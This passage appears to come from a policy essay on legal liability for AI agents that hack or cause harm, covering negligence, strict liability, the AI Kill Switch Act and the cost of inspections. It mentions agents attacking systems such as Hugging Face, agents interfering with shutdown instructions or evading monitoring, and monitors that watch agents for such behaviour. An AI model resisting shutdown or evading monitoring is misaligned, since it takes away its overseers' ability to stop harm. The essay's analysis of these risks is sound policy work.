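### Relying on existing American law

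The White House prefers to use existing laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety depends on making "the creators" of AI "liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force ordered companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Eastland notes that the force did not say what would happen to companies that refused.

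The hacking statute is poorly suited to these cases because prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the unauthorised access and knew the facts that made it unauthorised. A company that has never studied its agents is the hardest to convict under this test. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not bring a hacking charge over the recent incidents under the present wording. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that companies can no longer plead ignorance, because only the first company to suffer such an incident could say that it had not known what agents might do.

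Weil, quoted by Stanciuc, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be responsible under current law. This is disputed for civil claims, since Ramakrishnan thinks a jury could find the release of a dangerous model negligent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair business practices could already support claims, but he still encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

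If courts use negligence, they will need a standard of care. As a guide to what a reasonable developer does, they might use the commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September. The commitment, which Trump called "morally binding", calls for companies to adopt "layers of controls and audits". Controls are mostly containment, and auditors can check them without knowing why an agent behaves as it does, so a firm that spent its safety budget on controls would have a good defence.

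California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act may have a similar effect. Ramakrishnan notes that both require large developers to publish safety protocols covering, among other things, models that commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Neither law makes a developer strictly liable to victims. But if a developer ignores its published protocol, victims can use this as evidence of carelessness, so developers may be tempted to promise only what they can easily do.

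### Bills that prescribe the precaution

A legislature can choose the precaution itself instead of leaving the choice to the firm. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would make leading AI companies build the capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could then order the companies to use that capacity. On 6 August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the bill that year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

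A compulsory switch can reduce what a strictly liable firm will pay for understanding. Suppose the switch always stops a hazardous agent partway through an attack, reducing the harm from $50 million to $30 million. Expected harm falls to $3 million, less than the $4 million cost of containment, so the firm releases every agent. The value of the 70% inspection to the firm falls from $2.22 million to $1.82 million. If the inspection cost $2 million, the firm would have bought it before the law but not after.

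The law would still leave society better off if the switch cost less than $0.78 million per agent. With the $2 million inspection and no switch, each agent costs society $3.78 million on average. With the switch and no inspection, it costs $3 million plus the price of the switch.

A company also has to know when to use its shutdown switch. The bill's text names systems that interfere with shutdown instructions or evade monitoring, according to Virtualization Review (2026). A company that could detect such behaviour only after the damage would get little use from its switch, so the bill may indirectly increase demand for monitors that detect an attack early. They could use the agent's written reasoning, its actions or its internal activity.

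Another bill, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write security standards for agents within a year of enactment. It appears to be the bill Forkast calls the Stop Rogue AI Act. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but that federal contractors would face pressure to meet them.

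One aim of this bill is to help companies identify the agents on their networks and who is behind them. That would make liability work better. A strictly liable firm that expects victims to trace only one attack in four has no reason to pay for containment, and its own inspection records can be used against it. If victims could trace every attack without those records, both containment and the 70% inspection would be worth buying.

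Congress could also require tests directly. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and estimate the risk of incidents such as loss of control. The government doesn't need to profit from the programme's discoveries, so it would not be deterred from funding research that competing firms could all use. But how much the tests revealed about why agents misbehave would depend on whether the testers could examine a model's internal computations.

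### Negligence with an inference from malfunctions

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence and make it easier for victims to prove. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The jury could find for the victim but would not have to, and the developer could try to show that it had taken reasonable care.

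Courts have long allowed this kind of inference. In 1863 an English court heard the case of a passer-by hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a merchant's upper window. Barrels rarely fall from windows unless someone has been careless, so the merchant had to show that he was not at fault. Many American states have a similar rule for products, under which a clear malfunction can be evidence of a defect.

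Some versions of the rule apply only if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this requirement does little to separate careless AI developers from careful ones, and offers two other tests. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. It could also ask whether the model violated a clear safety expectation of its users or third parties. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a malfunction under either test.

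Hugging Face would need one more change in the law, because negligence law mostly protects people and property and often doesn't cover purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but leaves the company with large investigation costs, for which tort law currently offers no remedy. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow from the hacking statute and recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what the statute forbids. In a partial precedent from 2023, New York's highest court let victims of a banker's fraud sue the bank for poor supervision, because the bank knew or should have known that he was a risk.

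What this rule would reward depends on what persuades juries. Suppose containment costs $6 million, so that firms release their agents by default. Let a be the chance that a jury finds against a firm whose agent did harm after the firm released it without an inspection, and let b be the chance if the agent had passed one. An uninspected agent costs the firm 5a on average, in millions of dollars. An inspected one costs 0.42 for containment after alarms, plus 1.5b in damages. The 70% inspection is therefore worth

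5a − 1.5b − 0.42.

Under strict liability, a and b are both 1, and the inspection is worth $3.08 million to the firm, the same as its value to society. If juries found against 80% of the firms that had not inspected and 30% of those that had, it would be worth $3.13 million, so the two rules would give firms almost the same incentive to inspect. If juries ignored inspections and found against half of all firms, it would be worth only $1.33 million.

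Ramakrishnan expects the malfunction rule to help victims who can't find expert witnesses. The rule leaves the developer to explain the attack. A developer has a strong answer if it knows why its agent attacked and can show that no available test would have revealed the danger. Without knowing the cause, it can only ask the jury to trust its procedures. An impressive sandbox might be enough to persuade the jurors, who would then be rewarding containment.

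Even with attentive juries, the rule would give a firm less reason to improve its inspection than strict liability would. A strictly liable firm would save $0.44 million per agent by raising the share of hazardous agents it catches from 70% to 80%. If juries excused 70% of firms that had inspected, regardless of the test's quality, the same improvement would save the firm only $0.09 million per agent, because victims already bear most of the harm it would prevent.
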